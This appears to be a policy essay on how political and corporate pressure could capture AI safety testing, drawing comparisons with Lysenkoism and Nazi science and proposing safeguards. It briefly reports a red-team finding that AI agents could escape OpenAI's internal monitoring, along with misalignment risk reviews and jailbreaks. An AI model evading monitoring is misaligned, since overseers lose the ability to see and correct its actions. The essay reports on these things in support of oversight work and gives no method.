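Americans on both sides of politics now accuse each other of repeating Lysenko's abuses. In May 2025 President Donald Trump signed an order on "gold standard science". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump is Restoring Gold Standard Science in America* (2025) lists the order's principles, which include reproducible results, unbiased peer review and scepticism about assumptions. Most of these fit Merton's norms for science. The White House also promises to stop people misusing science for political ends.

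In The Hastings Center's *Gold Dust*, the bioethicist Arthur Caplan objects that political appointees will decide whether research meets these standards, and he compares this with Lysenkoism and Nazi science. He says the United States has never before let politicians make the final decision about which science is credible. The AD-X2 affair seems to be a counterexample, because the Post Office preferred a Senate committee's view to the Bureau's tests.

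In *Can we compare Donald Trump's health chief to Soviet science boss*, Crease (2025) compares the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr, with Lysenko, while acknowledging that Stalin killed and imprisoned opponents and the American government does not. On the other side, at a book launch in London, the biologist Richard Dawkins compared current claims about gender with Lysenko's claims about plants. *The Technocrats Are Falling as Their Ideology Fails*, an article on the conservative website HotAir, makes the same charge against diversity programmes, climate policy and the response to COVID-19.

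Both sides get some of the history wrong. Crease writes that Lysenko had lost his influence by the time Stalin died, but Lysenko kept it under Khrushchev. The HotAir article blames Lysenko's doctrine for famines that killed millions. In *Mixing Politics and Science*, the biologist J. Scott Turner complains that people of many political views use the story for "glib moralizing", and admits he has done so too. Turner himself blames diversity programmes for politicising American science.

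The comparison with Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union is apt when officials use their power over jobs, money or publication to settle a question that evidence could answer, and punish scientists who report a different answer. It is strongest when no independent body can repeat the tests and publish the results. It does not apply to officials who are merely wrong or who choose a policy that most scientists dislike. By this standard, Weeks acted a little like Lysenko's patrons, but he failed because others could check the Bureau's work and defend its director.

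Kennedy's conduct meets part of the test. Crease reports that Kennedy dismissed all 17 members of an expert committee on vaccines and ordered a public health agency to revise its website to match his views on the causes of autism. But he did not control the medical journals, and one refused his demand to retract a study of vaccines.

The charge about gender or diversity would partly meet the test if a university or funding agency punished researchers for their findings or made jobs depend on political statements. Critics of climate or COVID-19 policy would also need to show that officials blocked or punished contrary results, because agreement among experts is not evidence of coercion.

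A government can also do great harm without meeting the test. Pappas (2024), in *Lysenko, Mbeki, and RFK Jr*, describes how South Africa's elected president, Thabo Mbeki, gave official standing to people who denied that HIV causes AIDS. In 2000 about 5,000 scientists and others signed a public statement of the evidence against this view. Mbeki did not ban virology or imprison his critics, but he continued to doubt the evidence, and his government's denial may have caused more than 300,000 unnecessary deaths between 2000 and 2005.

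## Where can political pressure reach AI safety work today?

Thabo Mbeki could not stop virologists from publishing what they knew about HIV, because they worked in laboratories all over the world. Far fewer people can directly test whether an advanced AI model is dangerous. Most of them work for the company that built it, for a small government institute, or for an outside evaluator that the company has given access.

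Any government, now or later, could use these arrangements to put pressure on AI safety work. In May 2026 the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warned that a well-meant regulatory choke point would become "a tool of political power" for whichever administration inherited it. This section therefore covers what a government could do, whatever one thinks of those now in office.

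### Who holds the knowledge?

Safety testers try to find out whether a model could help someone do serious harm, such as breaking into a power company's computers, and whether it behaves as its developer intended. What they can find depends on their access. Testers with only a customer's access can send the model questions and read its answers, which may reveal a fault but can hardly rule one out. Those with more access can also study a version of the model without the safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests, or inspect its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and the records of its training.

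| Who does the work | Who chooses the leaders | Who pays | Access to closed models | Who can stop publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US testing centre | Commerce Department | US government | Whatever developers agree to | Commerce Department and White House |
| British AI Security Institute | Ministers and senior officials | British government | Whatever developers agree to | Ministers, and developers for confidential details |
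| EU AI Office | European Commission | EU budget | Can demand documents and access by law | European Commission |
| China's internet regulator | Communist Party and state | State | Can require tests by law | Communist Party and state |
| Developers | Boards, founders and investors | Customers and investors | Complete | Company managers |
| Outside evaluators | Their own boards | Donors, and in some cases clients | Whatever developers agree to | Developers, for confidential details |
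| Universities | Usually their own governing bodies | Governments, students, donors and companies | Usually a customer's | Usually nobody, but a funder can end a project |

AI developers know the most about their own models and decide which outsiders may examine them. With OpenAI's permission, two researchers, one from METR, a non-profit evaluator in California, and one from Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system the company used to monitor its own AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to escape monitoring, according to METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026).

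METR also reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developer did not intend. METR agreed with the conclusion but called the company's report "far from adequate" for ruling out misalignment with confidence. The public version left out some of the examples that had led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked.

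An evaluator can publish serious criticism of a developer, but the developer can then deny it further access. A government could get the same result by pressuring the developer, without contacting the evaluator.

University researchers can freely study open models, whose weights anyone can download, but many of these researchers need public grants. In April 2026 the White House dismissed the whole board of the National Science Foundation, the main American funder of basic research outside medicine. Times Higher Education's *National Science Foundation's future in doubt after board cull* (2026) reports that this left the foundation with no board, director or deputy director. The physics federation AIP notes that presidents choose the board's members for six-year terms, and that the foundation had already lost about a third of its staff since the start of 2025. None of this was aimed at AI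 safety in particular, but having terms longer than the president's did not protect the people who oversee research grants.

### The American testing centre

The US AI Safety Institute began under President Joe Biden as part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the renamed bureau from the AD-X2 affair. The institute had no power to compel developers, who agreed voluntarily to let it test their models.

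In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) gives as his reason that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", and says they would no longer limit innovators. Under its new mandate, the centre was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, assess foreign models for hidden flaws, and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

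The centre kept testing models and, according to the Miami Herald, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, when several more leading developers had just agreed to share their models before release. In April, however, the Commerce Department had chosen Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as the centre's director and replaced him within days. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports only that the department thanked Burns and decided on someone else. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, cites a Washington Post report that the White House had him removed after realising he had worked for Anthropic.

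Most people with experience of advanced models gained it at one of a few companies. A government might reasonably worry about a regulator's ties to a company it tests, but a rule against hiring people who have worked at those companies would exclude much of the available expertise.

His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Fall resigned in July after about three months. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the Commerce Department said that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would also act as head of the centre. Raman had been in office for only three weeks. The centre still had no permanent director in November.

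In June administration officials told the centre to pause its public reports on model reviews while agencies carried out a new executive order on AI, according to a Wall Street Journal article with unnamed sources, cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican like the president, praised the centre for exposing security flaws in Chinese models and asked the White House to let it publish where possible (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

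The centre has continued to publish some work, although later accounts say it stopped. NIST's webpage for the centre, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. In December NIST was inviting comments on the centre's draft guide to measuring "uplift", or how much AI helps people carry out a task. The pause seems to have mattered most for American models. If it continues, the public will have official findings about foreign products but not about the ones most Americans use.

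The centre's webpage uses its newest name, which replaces "AI" with the president's preferred term, "super intelligence". In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would start answering to Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. About six weeks later, Cairncross was also replaced, according to DiMolfetta's *Pentagon CIO replaces White House cyber director Sean Cairncross in major shakeup* (2026).

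In ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), critics quoted by the Associated Press fear that officials could now alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. The centre's budget is only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

The executive branch has therefore used its control over the centre's people, rules and publications within a single year. Elected governments routinely direct their agencies, and nobody has shown publicly that an official changed a finding about a model. But outsiders would struggle to detect such a change while the reports on American models stay unpublished.

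### Britain, the European Union and China

In February 2025, a few months before the United States renamed its AI Safety Institute, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the British one the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and other crimes. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The government presented the change as sharpening the institute's existing work, while critics saw it as dropping politically awkward harms.

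The British institute still tests American models and publishes what it finds. On 1 December 2026, it reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The test had no active defenders, and the models' usual safeguards were off. But the institute is part of a ministry and no act of Parliament established it, so ministers could narrow its remit again as easily as they did in 2025.

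The EU AI Office has much stronger legal powers. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and oversees developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act of 2024. The office can demand documents and run its own evaluations, and the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A panel of independent scientists can alert the office to risks. These powers make the office less dependent on developers' cooperation, but they also give politicians more reason to try to influence it. The Commission wants to attract AI companies as well as regulate them, and member states and foreign governments can press it to enforce the rules leniently.

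China has no single AI safety institute. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in 2025, is a network of existing universities and research institutes that represents the country in international discussions. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, decides which chatbots companies may offer to the public. It tests them for politically forbidden content as well as ordinary hazards, so the same approval covers both censorship and safety.

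### Release controls in the United States

The American government became much more involved in AI model releases in 2026, chiefly because models were getting better at hacking. In April Anthropic limited its Mythos model to selected organisations, which could use it to find and repair flaws in their own software. On 2 June President Donald Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which required agencies to set up a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to their strongest models up to 30 days before release.

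The order gave the central technical work to security agencies. According to Budd's letter, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency were to create a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability. They would also decide how capable a model had to be to fall under the framework. The NSA's director would decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers.

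On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on the company's new models. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, describes the action as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Anthropic had to withdraw its two most advanced models and could not restore them until 1 July. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI, under pressure from the administration, at first offered its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted.

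The administration finished the framework around the beginning of August but still had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued for the records under the Freedom of Information Act. An early release of 132 pages revealed the framework only "very partly", according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*.

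At the end of October the government refused to hand over the main documents, despite an agreement it made in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), a blog post based on the government's letter and index, says the government withheld 30 records totalling 60 pages, including the seven-page framework itself.

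#### The case for the measures

The administration's main argument is security. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) says the order will strengthen the country's cyber defences and protect critical infrastructure. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) likewise attributes the export controls to concern about the models' offensive cyber abilities. The British tests in December suggest this concern is well founded.

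Early access gives defenders time to repair software before attackers can use a new model against it. A government that waits for harm loses this benefit, because an attacker may have copied the data or damaged the network by then. Some secrecy also helps, because a detailed report on how a model broke into a network could guide attackers, and a developer that knew the exact test could train its model to score below the threshold. The NSA also knows about threats and weaknesses that a civilian centre may not be able to discuss.

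Several critics accept this much. The Brennan Center calls the risks to national security serious, and Budd supports giving the NSA a role but asks that the civilian centre's research stay public.

#### The case against them

Much of the criticism concerns how the government used its power in June. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the action against Anthropic "entirely arbitrary". An Amazon report of a way around the model's safeguards apparently prompted it, and the government had no agreed threshold or formal test to apply. The administration was already quarrelling with Anthropic, so *Transformer* could not tell whether officials were responding to a danger or punishing a company they disliked.

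Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* also argue that the framework is not really voluntary and amounts to licensing. The order itself rules out licensing, and Just Security, a legal website, expected courts to block any compulsory scheme without a legal basis. But courts can intervene only if a company is willing to sue. Anthropic had its models back in 19 days, sooner than most lawsuits end, and a developer that has just seen a rival's product disappear has a strong reason to cooperate instead.

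The framework may also miss important models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) explains that the framework leaves out open models, including the strongest Chinese ones. Tech Policy Press warns that any threshold based on the computing power used in training would be easy to evade, because developers can make a model much more capable afterwards with little extra computing. Because the framework is secret, outsiders can't tell whether it has this flaw.

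The known facts of the June action fit both a hurried response to a real danger and retaliation against a disliked company. Publishing the rules would make it easier to tell the two apart next time. Security is a good reason to hide the details of a test, but a much weaker reason to hide who counts as a "trusted partner" or which law authorises the scheme. Protect Democracy had asked about both. A later administration could use the same unpublished rules to delay a company that had criticised it, and cite security as this one does.

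### When a company restricts safety work

Safety researchers can also come under pressure from their employer. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both sides' accounts.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he had been told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about their dismissal had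 discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The public evidence does not show who was right. OpenAI has real secrets to protect, such as model weights and security weaknesses, and a well-meaning safety researcher could mishandle them. But the dismissals could frighten other staff even if the company's account is accurate. Employees who can't tell which conversation with an evaluator broke the rules may talk to evaluators less.

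An outside evaluator of OpenAI depends on insiders to tell it where to look, and the company employs all of them. If they cannot speak freely, the evaluator may miss problems. The Kaiser Wilhelm Society's 1933 order against taking complaints outside carried the same risk, although OpenAI's staff are far safer than the society's were.

Nothing suggests that a government was involved in the dismissals. But a company that can restrict its researchers for its own reasons could also do so to please a government that buys its products or controls their release. This would be a commercial form of self-coordination, and officials might not need to ask for it.

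### Can safety methods serve censorship?

Political pressure can also change what safety work is for. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that methods for making models refuse harmful requests are "dual-use", able to do harm as well as good. Their paper won an award at one of the largest machine learning conferences.

Suppose a developer wants a model to refuse questions about making nerve gas. The developer collects thousands of such questions, has people or another model mark refusals as better than helpful answers, and adjusts the model until it refuses similar questions it has not seen before. A censor could follow the same steps with questions about a massacre.

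Ball and Hackemann find three stages at which a developer can shape a model's answers:

- Before training, it can remove unwanted text from the data. This takes enormous resources, but the model then never learns what the text contained.
- After the main training, it can reward preferred answers or train the model to follow written principles. This is cheaper and fairly lasting, though a determined user can sometimes get round it.
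- While people are using the model, it can add hidden instructions or run a filter that blocks certain answers. This costs little and takes effect at once, but leaves the model's knowledge intact.

China requires AI-generated content to reflect "socialist core values". The regulator reportedly has companies prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether a model gives "safe" answers, and another 5,000 to 10,000 that the model must refuse. About half of the questions it must refuse concern political ideology or criticism of the Communist Party. Journalists also watched the Chinese model Yi-large write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal.

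Censorship can spread unintentionally. Some Western models avoid sensitive subjects when prompted in simplified Chinese because they were trained on censored Chinese text.

Companies can do similar things for their own reasons. Elon Musk announced that he would "fix" answers he disliked from Grok, his company's chatbot, and its political tone soon changed, apparently because of new hidden instructions. An instruction to be more "politically incorrect" also led it to praise Hitler. Ball and Hackemann add that the Trump administration has pressed companies to remove instructions about diversity. Lutnick's 2025 complaint about censorship shows that this administration feared the same kind of misuse by its opponents.

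Most of the censorship that Ball and Hackemann describe uses simple tools such as keyword lists and hidden instructions. Their examples show that safety methods can serve a censor, but not that recent safety research has made censorship much worse. This is a more serious problem for their subtitle's suggestion that the alignment community is to blame than two points they concede: governments can ban a chatbot without help from safety researchers, and courts in free countries can stop some abuses. On the second point, they note that the American constitution may protect a company that slants its own model.

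Future safety research might help dictatorships censor AI models. Safety researchers are trying to stop jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get a model to answer questions it has learned to refuse. Success would keep weapons instructions from criminals, but it would also stop someone under a dictatorship from getting a truthful answer out of a censored model. Ball and Hackemann do not want to halt this research, because they think unsafe models would do serious harm too.

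The Soviet anti-plague system had the same problem when the weapons programme drew on its work. In both cases, doing good technical work does not settle who decides how to use it. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) distinguishes censorship from other kinds of refusal because it enforces political or institutional rules. A safety institute that measures only how reliably a model refuses would give a high score to a perfectly censored model.

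### How AI differs from the historical cases

The most important difference from the historical cases is the severity of the punishment. Soviet geneticists risked prison, labour camps or death, whereas an American evaluator who loses a government post can criticise the decision in a newspaper and look for another job. The historical cases therefore show how institutions can give way to political pressure, but they are a poor guide to how often institutions will do so when the pressure is milder.

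Private companies also own most of the knowledge. Stalin's government employed nearly all Soviet scientists, and German professors were civil servants, so officials could change research by changing appointments. The American government must persuade or pressure a few rich companies, which can hire lawyers and appeal to the public. This gives researchers some protection from the state, but leaves them with few other employers if the companies adopt the same views.

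China is the only country with an official doctrine that AI researchers must respect, and that doctrine mostly concerns what models may say about politics. The American measures look closer to a democracy's secrecy about a real hazard, such as Britain's after the Windscale fire, and none of them resembles the Soviet ban on genetics.

AI tests are in one way much easier to check than Lysenko's wheat experiments, because two institutes can test identical copies of a model, while no two fields have the same soil and weather. Anyone with enough computing power can do this with an open model. A closed model is more like Compound 19, since outsiders need the owner's permission to examine it, and the owner can change or withdraw the model before they do.

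AI also changes much faster. When Soviet biologists returned to genetics after 17 years, the facts about genes still held, but a finding about a particular AI model may matter for only a few months. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to its first users in late June 2026, and by the start of December the British institute was reporting on GPT-6.2. A government could therefore suppress an awkward result almost as effectively by delaying it for half a year as by banning it.

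Finally, AI safety has weaker traditions to fall back on. German physicists could agree on what counted as good physics, and anti-plague workers had decades of training in how to handle dangerous cultures. AI evaluators still disagree about how to measure a model's abilities and how much evidence is enough to show that it is safe. An official who wants a softer conclusion may therefore find a respected expert who already holds it, without having to promote someone like Lysenko.

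## What would make AI safety institutions and knowledge harder to capture?

Some protections make it harder for a government to silence the people who test AI models. Others are meant to ensure that when it does silence some of them, somebody else can still publish what they found. Scientists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union had little protection of either kind.

### Legal independence and fixed terms

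A legislature can set up a testing body by law, give its head a term of several years, and let ministers remove the head only for misconduct. An official who dislikes a finding then has to wait for the head's term to end, prove misconduct, or change the law in public.

Secure tenure protects a board's members only if the government can't easily rewrite the law. German professors had secure posts until the Civil Service Law of 1933 let the government dismiss them. Members of the Soviet Academy held their seats for life, so the government left most of them in place and added new members to outvote them. A law that protects a board's members should therefore also fix the board's size.

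In the United States this protection has become much weaker. The law used to let the president remove members of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, only for reasons such as neglect of duty. President Trump dismissed one member, Rebecca Slaughter, anyway, and on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the limits on his power were unconstitutional. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), members of dozens of similar agencies can probably no longer rely on such limits either. The Court upheld them for the governors of the central bank, the Federal Reserve, because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI agency would not have.

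The Court held that an agency uses the president's power when it enforces a law against private parties, for example by making rules or suing companies. An AI regulator that could block a model would clearly be using that power. A body that only tests models and publishes the results might not be, but the Court declined to say where the line is.

Congress could still require the Senate to approve a director, or require board decisions to win enough votes that at least one minority-party member has to agree. The Congressional Research Service warns that rules like these could leave an agency slow or unable to act. That is a serious defect in a testing body, because a president who wanted to silence it could leave the seats empty.

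Fixed terms also don't stop informal pressure. Chris Fall resigned from the US testing centre after three months, and a fixed term would not have prevented that. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) describes the centre's new reporting line to the White House as informal, so a law about appointments might not affect it.

#### Independence against democratic accountability

Supporters of the ruling see it as a gain for democracy, because voters can remove a president but not a commissioner. The Pacific Legal Foundation's *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter* gives the example of Leachco, a small Oklahoma company that the Consumer Product Safety Commission pursued for four years over a supposed hazard. The agency's own judge sided with Leachco, but the commission cancelled his decision so that other companies could not use it, and eventually dropped the case. An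 AI agency with that much freedom could keep a harmless model off the market for years.

There is also a democratic case for independence. Voters can judge how a president handles AI only if somebody can publish results that the president dislikes. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) points out that Congress gave many agencies their powers on the assumption that they would have some independence from the White House. After the Supreme Court's ruling, the president has those powers without the restraint that the agencies' independence provided.

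Independent testing and democratic control conflict less if the people who test a model don't also decide whether to restrict it. Elected officials would make that decision and answer to voters for it. Testers would determine only what they had found and when to publish it. The AD-X2 affair ended roughly this way. The battery powder went back on sale by mail, but the Bureau of Standards never had to say that it worked.

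### Several funders

A body with a single funder can lose its income through one decision. In Hungary, the government took over the Academy of Sciences' research budget before it took over the institutes.

But having several funders does little to protect an institution if its administrators would rather comply with the government. For example, administrators wanted ancestry paperwork even from the privately funded Kaiser Wilhelm institutes.

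Outside evaluators such as METR can look for new donors when one leaves, whereas the US testing centre depends on the federal budget. But fundraising takes time away from testing, and donors can have interests of their own. AI companies could easily fund more tests, but they are the ones being tested. A law could make every large developer pay into a common fund whose trustees choose the evaluators. That would stop a company from punishing its own evaluator, but a government would probably want to appoint the trustees.

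Several donors can also stop paying at the same time, for instance if they all made their money in AI shares and the market falls.

### Evidence in several countries

The truth about Sverdlovsk came out partly because two pathologists had kept tissue that the KGB never seized. If more people had held the evidence, its survival would have depended less on luck.

An awkward finding is harder to suppress when several organisations hold copies of it. Suppose four organisations each have a copy, and each has a 70% chance of being silenced. If these chances are independent, the probability that all four are silenced is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%. The finding then has about a 76% chance of getting out, compared with 30% if only one organisation held it.

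If there is also a 0.3 chance that a common cause, such as a secrecy order, silences all four at once, the probability of complete silence becomes 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.24, or about 0.47. The four still face their separate risks in the other 0.7 of cases.

| Number of custodians | No common cause | 0.1 chance of a common cause | 0.3 chance of a common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
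| 4 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.34 |

Part of the increase from 0.24 to 0.47 comes from adding a new danger. If each custodian's total risk stays at 0.7, and the common cause accounts for 0.3 of it, the result is about 0.37, which is still about 1.5 times 0.24.

If there is a 0.3 chance that a common cause silences every custodian, adding custodians can't bring the risk of total silence below 0.3. For a group of four, cutting that chance to 0.1 reduces the risk slightly more than recruiting four more custodians would. The best new custodian is therefore one beyond the reach of the government, company or donor that could silence the others.

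An American developer, an American evaluator and the American testing centre do not meet this standard very well. Anthropic and OpenAI are fierce competitors, but the US government got both to limit new models in the summer of 2026 (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*).

#### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is the most developed attempt to build a shared body of knowledge about AI risks. Governments requested it at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England, and Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, chairs it. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, each nominated a member of its advisory panel. The experts still had full discretion over the content, according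 to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Bengio (2026) states that the panel gave only technical feedback and that the report endorses no particular policy.

The second edition tested this arrangement. The US Commerce Department was named as a supporter of the first edition in 2025. In 2026 the United States commented on drafts but declined to back the final version, and did not say why. China, Britain and the EU were still among the report's backers, and the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, could not stop or delay publication by withdrawing its support.

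It was a fairly gentle test, since the United States seems only to have withheld its name. Pressure on Britain would be harder to withstand. The British government commissioned the report and houses the secretariat in its AI Security Institute, according to the International AI Safety Report (2026). The experts also summarise existing evidence and do not test closed models themselves, so they can't preserve unreleased results.

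The United Nations now also has a scientific panel on AI, with 40 members from every region. It produced its first report in July 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. A second panel with a different host makes it harder to suppress a summary of the evidence. But if both panels depend on what the same few companies and institutes choose to publish, neither can summarize evidence that those organizations withhold.

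#### Wide distribution against security

Each additional custodian gives thieves another target. If each has a 5 per cent chance of losing its copy to a spy or a criminal in a given year, four custodians have about a 19 per cent chance of losing at least one copy. That risk may be acceptable for a finding that a model can help people break into power stations. It is much less acceptable for the method the model used, and accepting it for the model's weights would be reckless.

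People who favour secrecy are right about the method, but officials can take the same argument too far. For example, officials refused to release Soviet research on defence against germs, even though ordinary journals had already published some of it.

Dozens of organisations could hold just the conclusion, the date and the testers' names, while two or three secure institutes in different countries held the full record. A laboratory can also publish a digital fingerprint of a report it has to keep secret. A standard program turns the file into a short string of characters, and changing even one comma produces a completely different string. Anyone who reads the full report years later can run the program again to check that nobody has rewritten it. This check could have exposed Wilhelm Beiglböck, the doctor who altered his records of the Dachau seawater experiments, if he had lodged a fingerprint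 of the originals, but it would not catch someone who wrote false records from the start.

### Publication duties

If the law requires a laboratory to report by a certain date, a missing report is a sign of trouble. Without that requirement, outsiders can't tell whether the laboratory found nothing or had to keep quiet. The law also has to name who receives the report, which Germany's 1931 guidelines did not do. The recipient should not be able to suppress the report, as the British government did with the full report on the Windscale fire.

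California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, is the best-known publication law for AI. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), it requires certain developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and a report on each new model before they release it. They must also send risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services and report critical safety incidents to it within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

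Under California's transparency law for frontier AI models, the public will see much less than the state does. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* reports that the state will publish only anonymised yearly summaries of incidents, starting in 2027. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, assessments of models that companies use only internally stay confidential, and legislators cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

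SB 53 also applies to companies, not to the federal testing centre. The centre had no comparable duty to publish when officials told it to pause its public reports in June 2026. Congress could require it to publish a summary of each test within, say, 90 days, and to list any tests whose results it was withholding, so that readers would at least know what was missing.

Requiring companies to publish what they find can discourage them from looking for problems. They may run fewer tests, or write safety frameworks too vague to break. Requiring companies to test, with outsiders choosing some of the tests, would reduce this danger but take more of the companies' time and money.

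### Whistleblower laws

A whistleblower law protects employees from dismissal or other punishment for reporting a danger. The Kaiser Wilhelm Society's order of 1933 did the opposite by forbidding staff to take complaints outside the Society. But denunciation also helped both dictatorships control scientists, so a good law has to protect people who report honestly without rewarding self-serving accusations.

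California and the European Union both now have such laws for AI. The table draws on the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* for California, and on eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* and artificialintelligenceact.eu for the EU.

| | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Start of protection for AI reports | January 2026 | August 2026 |
| People protected | Employees only | Employees, contractors and suppliers |
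| Dangers covered | Any breach of the law; safety staff may also report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law | Breaches of the AI Act |
| Official recipients | State attorney general and federal authorities | EU AI Office and national authorities |
| Important gap | High threshold for a "catastrophic" danger | Some member states may be slow to apply the rules |

California's law is strongest against false public statements. If a large developer materially misleads the public about how it manages catastrophic risks, any employee who reports this to the authorities has legal protection. Companies also may not use contracts or internal policies to prevent protected reports, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person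 who made the report monthly updates on their response, and brief the board every quarter. A successful plaintiff can recover legal fees, according to the California Legislature.

The gaps matter most to the people best placed to notice a problem. Developers often hire contractors to attack their models in search of faults, but legislators removed contractors from the bill. Outside evaluators have no protection either. California's *Labor Code section 1107* counts a danger as catastrophic only if a single incident threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in damage. To be protected, an engineer who expects 40 deaths would have to show that the company had broken some other law. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, which excludes attacks that a person directs.

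The state can fine an employer at most $10,000 for retaliation, a trivial sum for a company with $500 million in revenue, though an employee's own lawsuit could cost the company far more. The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, whose pressure an American tester might most need to report.

The list of recipients also omits outside evaluators, so an employee who took a concern to METR could not rely on the sections that protect a report to the attorney general. Conversations of this kind were in dispute when OpenAI dismissed three researchers in October 2026, although the company says safety concerns were not the reason.

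The EU protects more kinds of worker, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes a secure reporting tool that the AI Office already has. Whoever handles a report normally has three months to say what is happening, or six in exceptional cases, which is a long time in AI. The EU's rules would also probably do little for an employee working in San Francisco.

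These laws can also make companies more secretive internally. A manager who fears a leak may tell fewer people about a dangerous result, which leaves fewer people able to notice a problem.

### Refusal lines agreed in advance

Institutions usually gave in by small steps. The Kaiser Wilhelm Society's administrators accepted a questionnaire, then a deadline, then a list of names, and there was never an obvious moment to stop. A group can protect itself by deciding in advance what it will refuse to do and what will happen if someone asks it to. For example, the staff of a testing institute could announce that they will not sign a report if anyone outside the testing team has changed its conclusions. If a minister insists on a change, each tester already knows what the others have promised, and the public will notice if the signatures are missing.

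Refusal worked best when many people threatened to leave quickly and the government had no replacements, as at the Bureau of Standards in 1953. Fritz Haber resigned on principle in 1933, but he was almost alone and the ministries soon filled his post. When the US National Academy of Sciences withdrew from the fellowship programme, universities took over on the terms it had rejected. So an organisation deciding which terms to refuse needs the agreement of those that could take its place, which for an AI evaluator means the other evaluators.

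California requires a limited modern form of advance commitment. A large developer has to write a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and breaks the law if it ignores it. It can change the framework, but has to publish its reasons. These commitments mainly restrain the company's commercial ambitions. They do not cover what it would do if a government asked it to hide a result.

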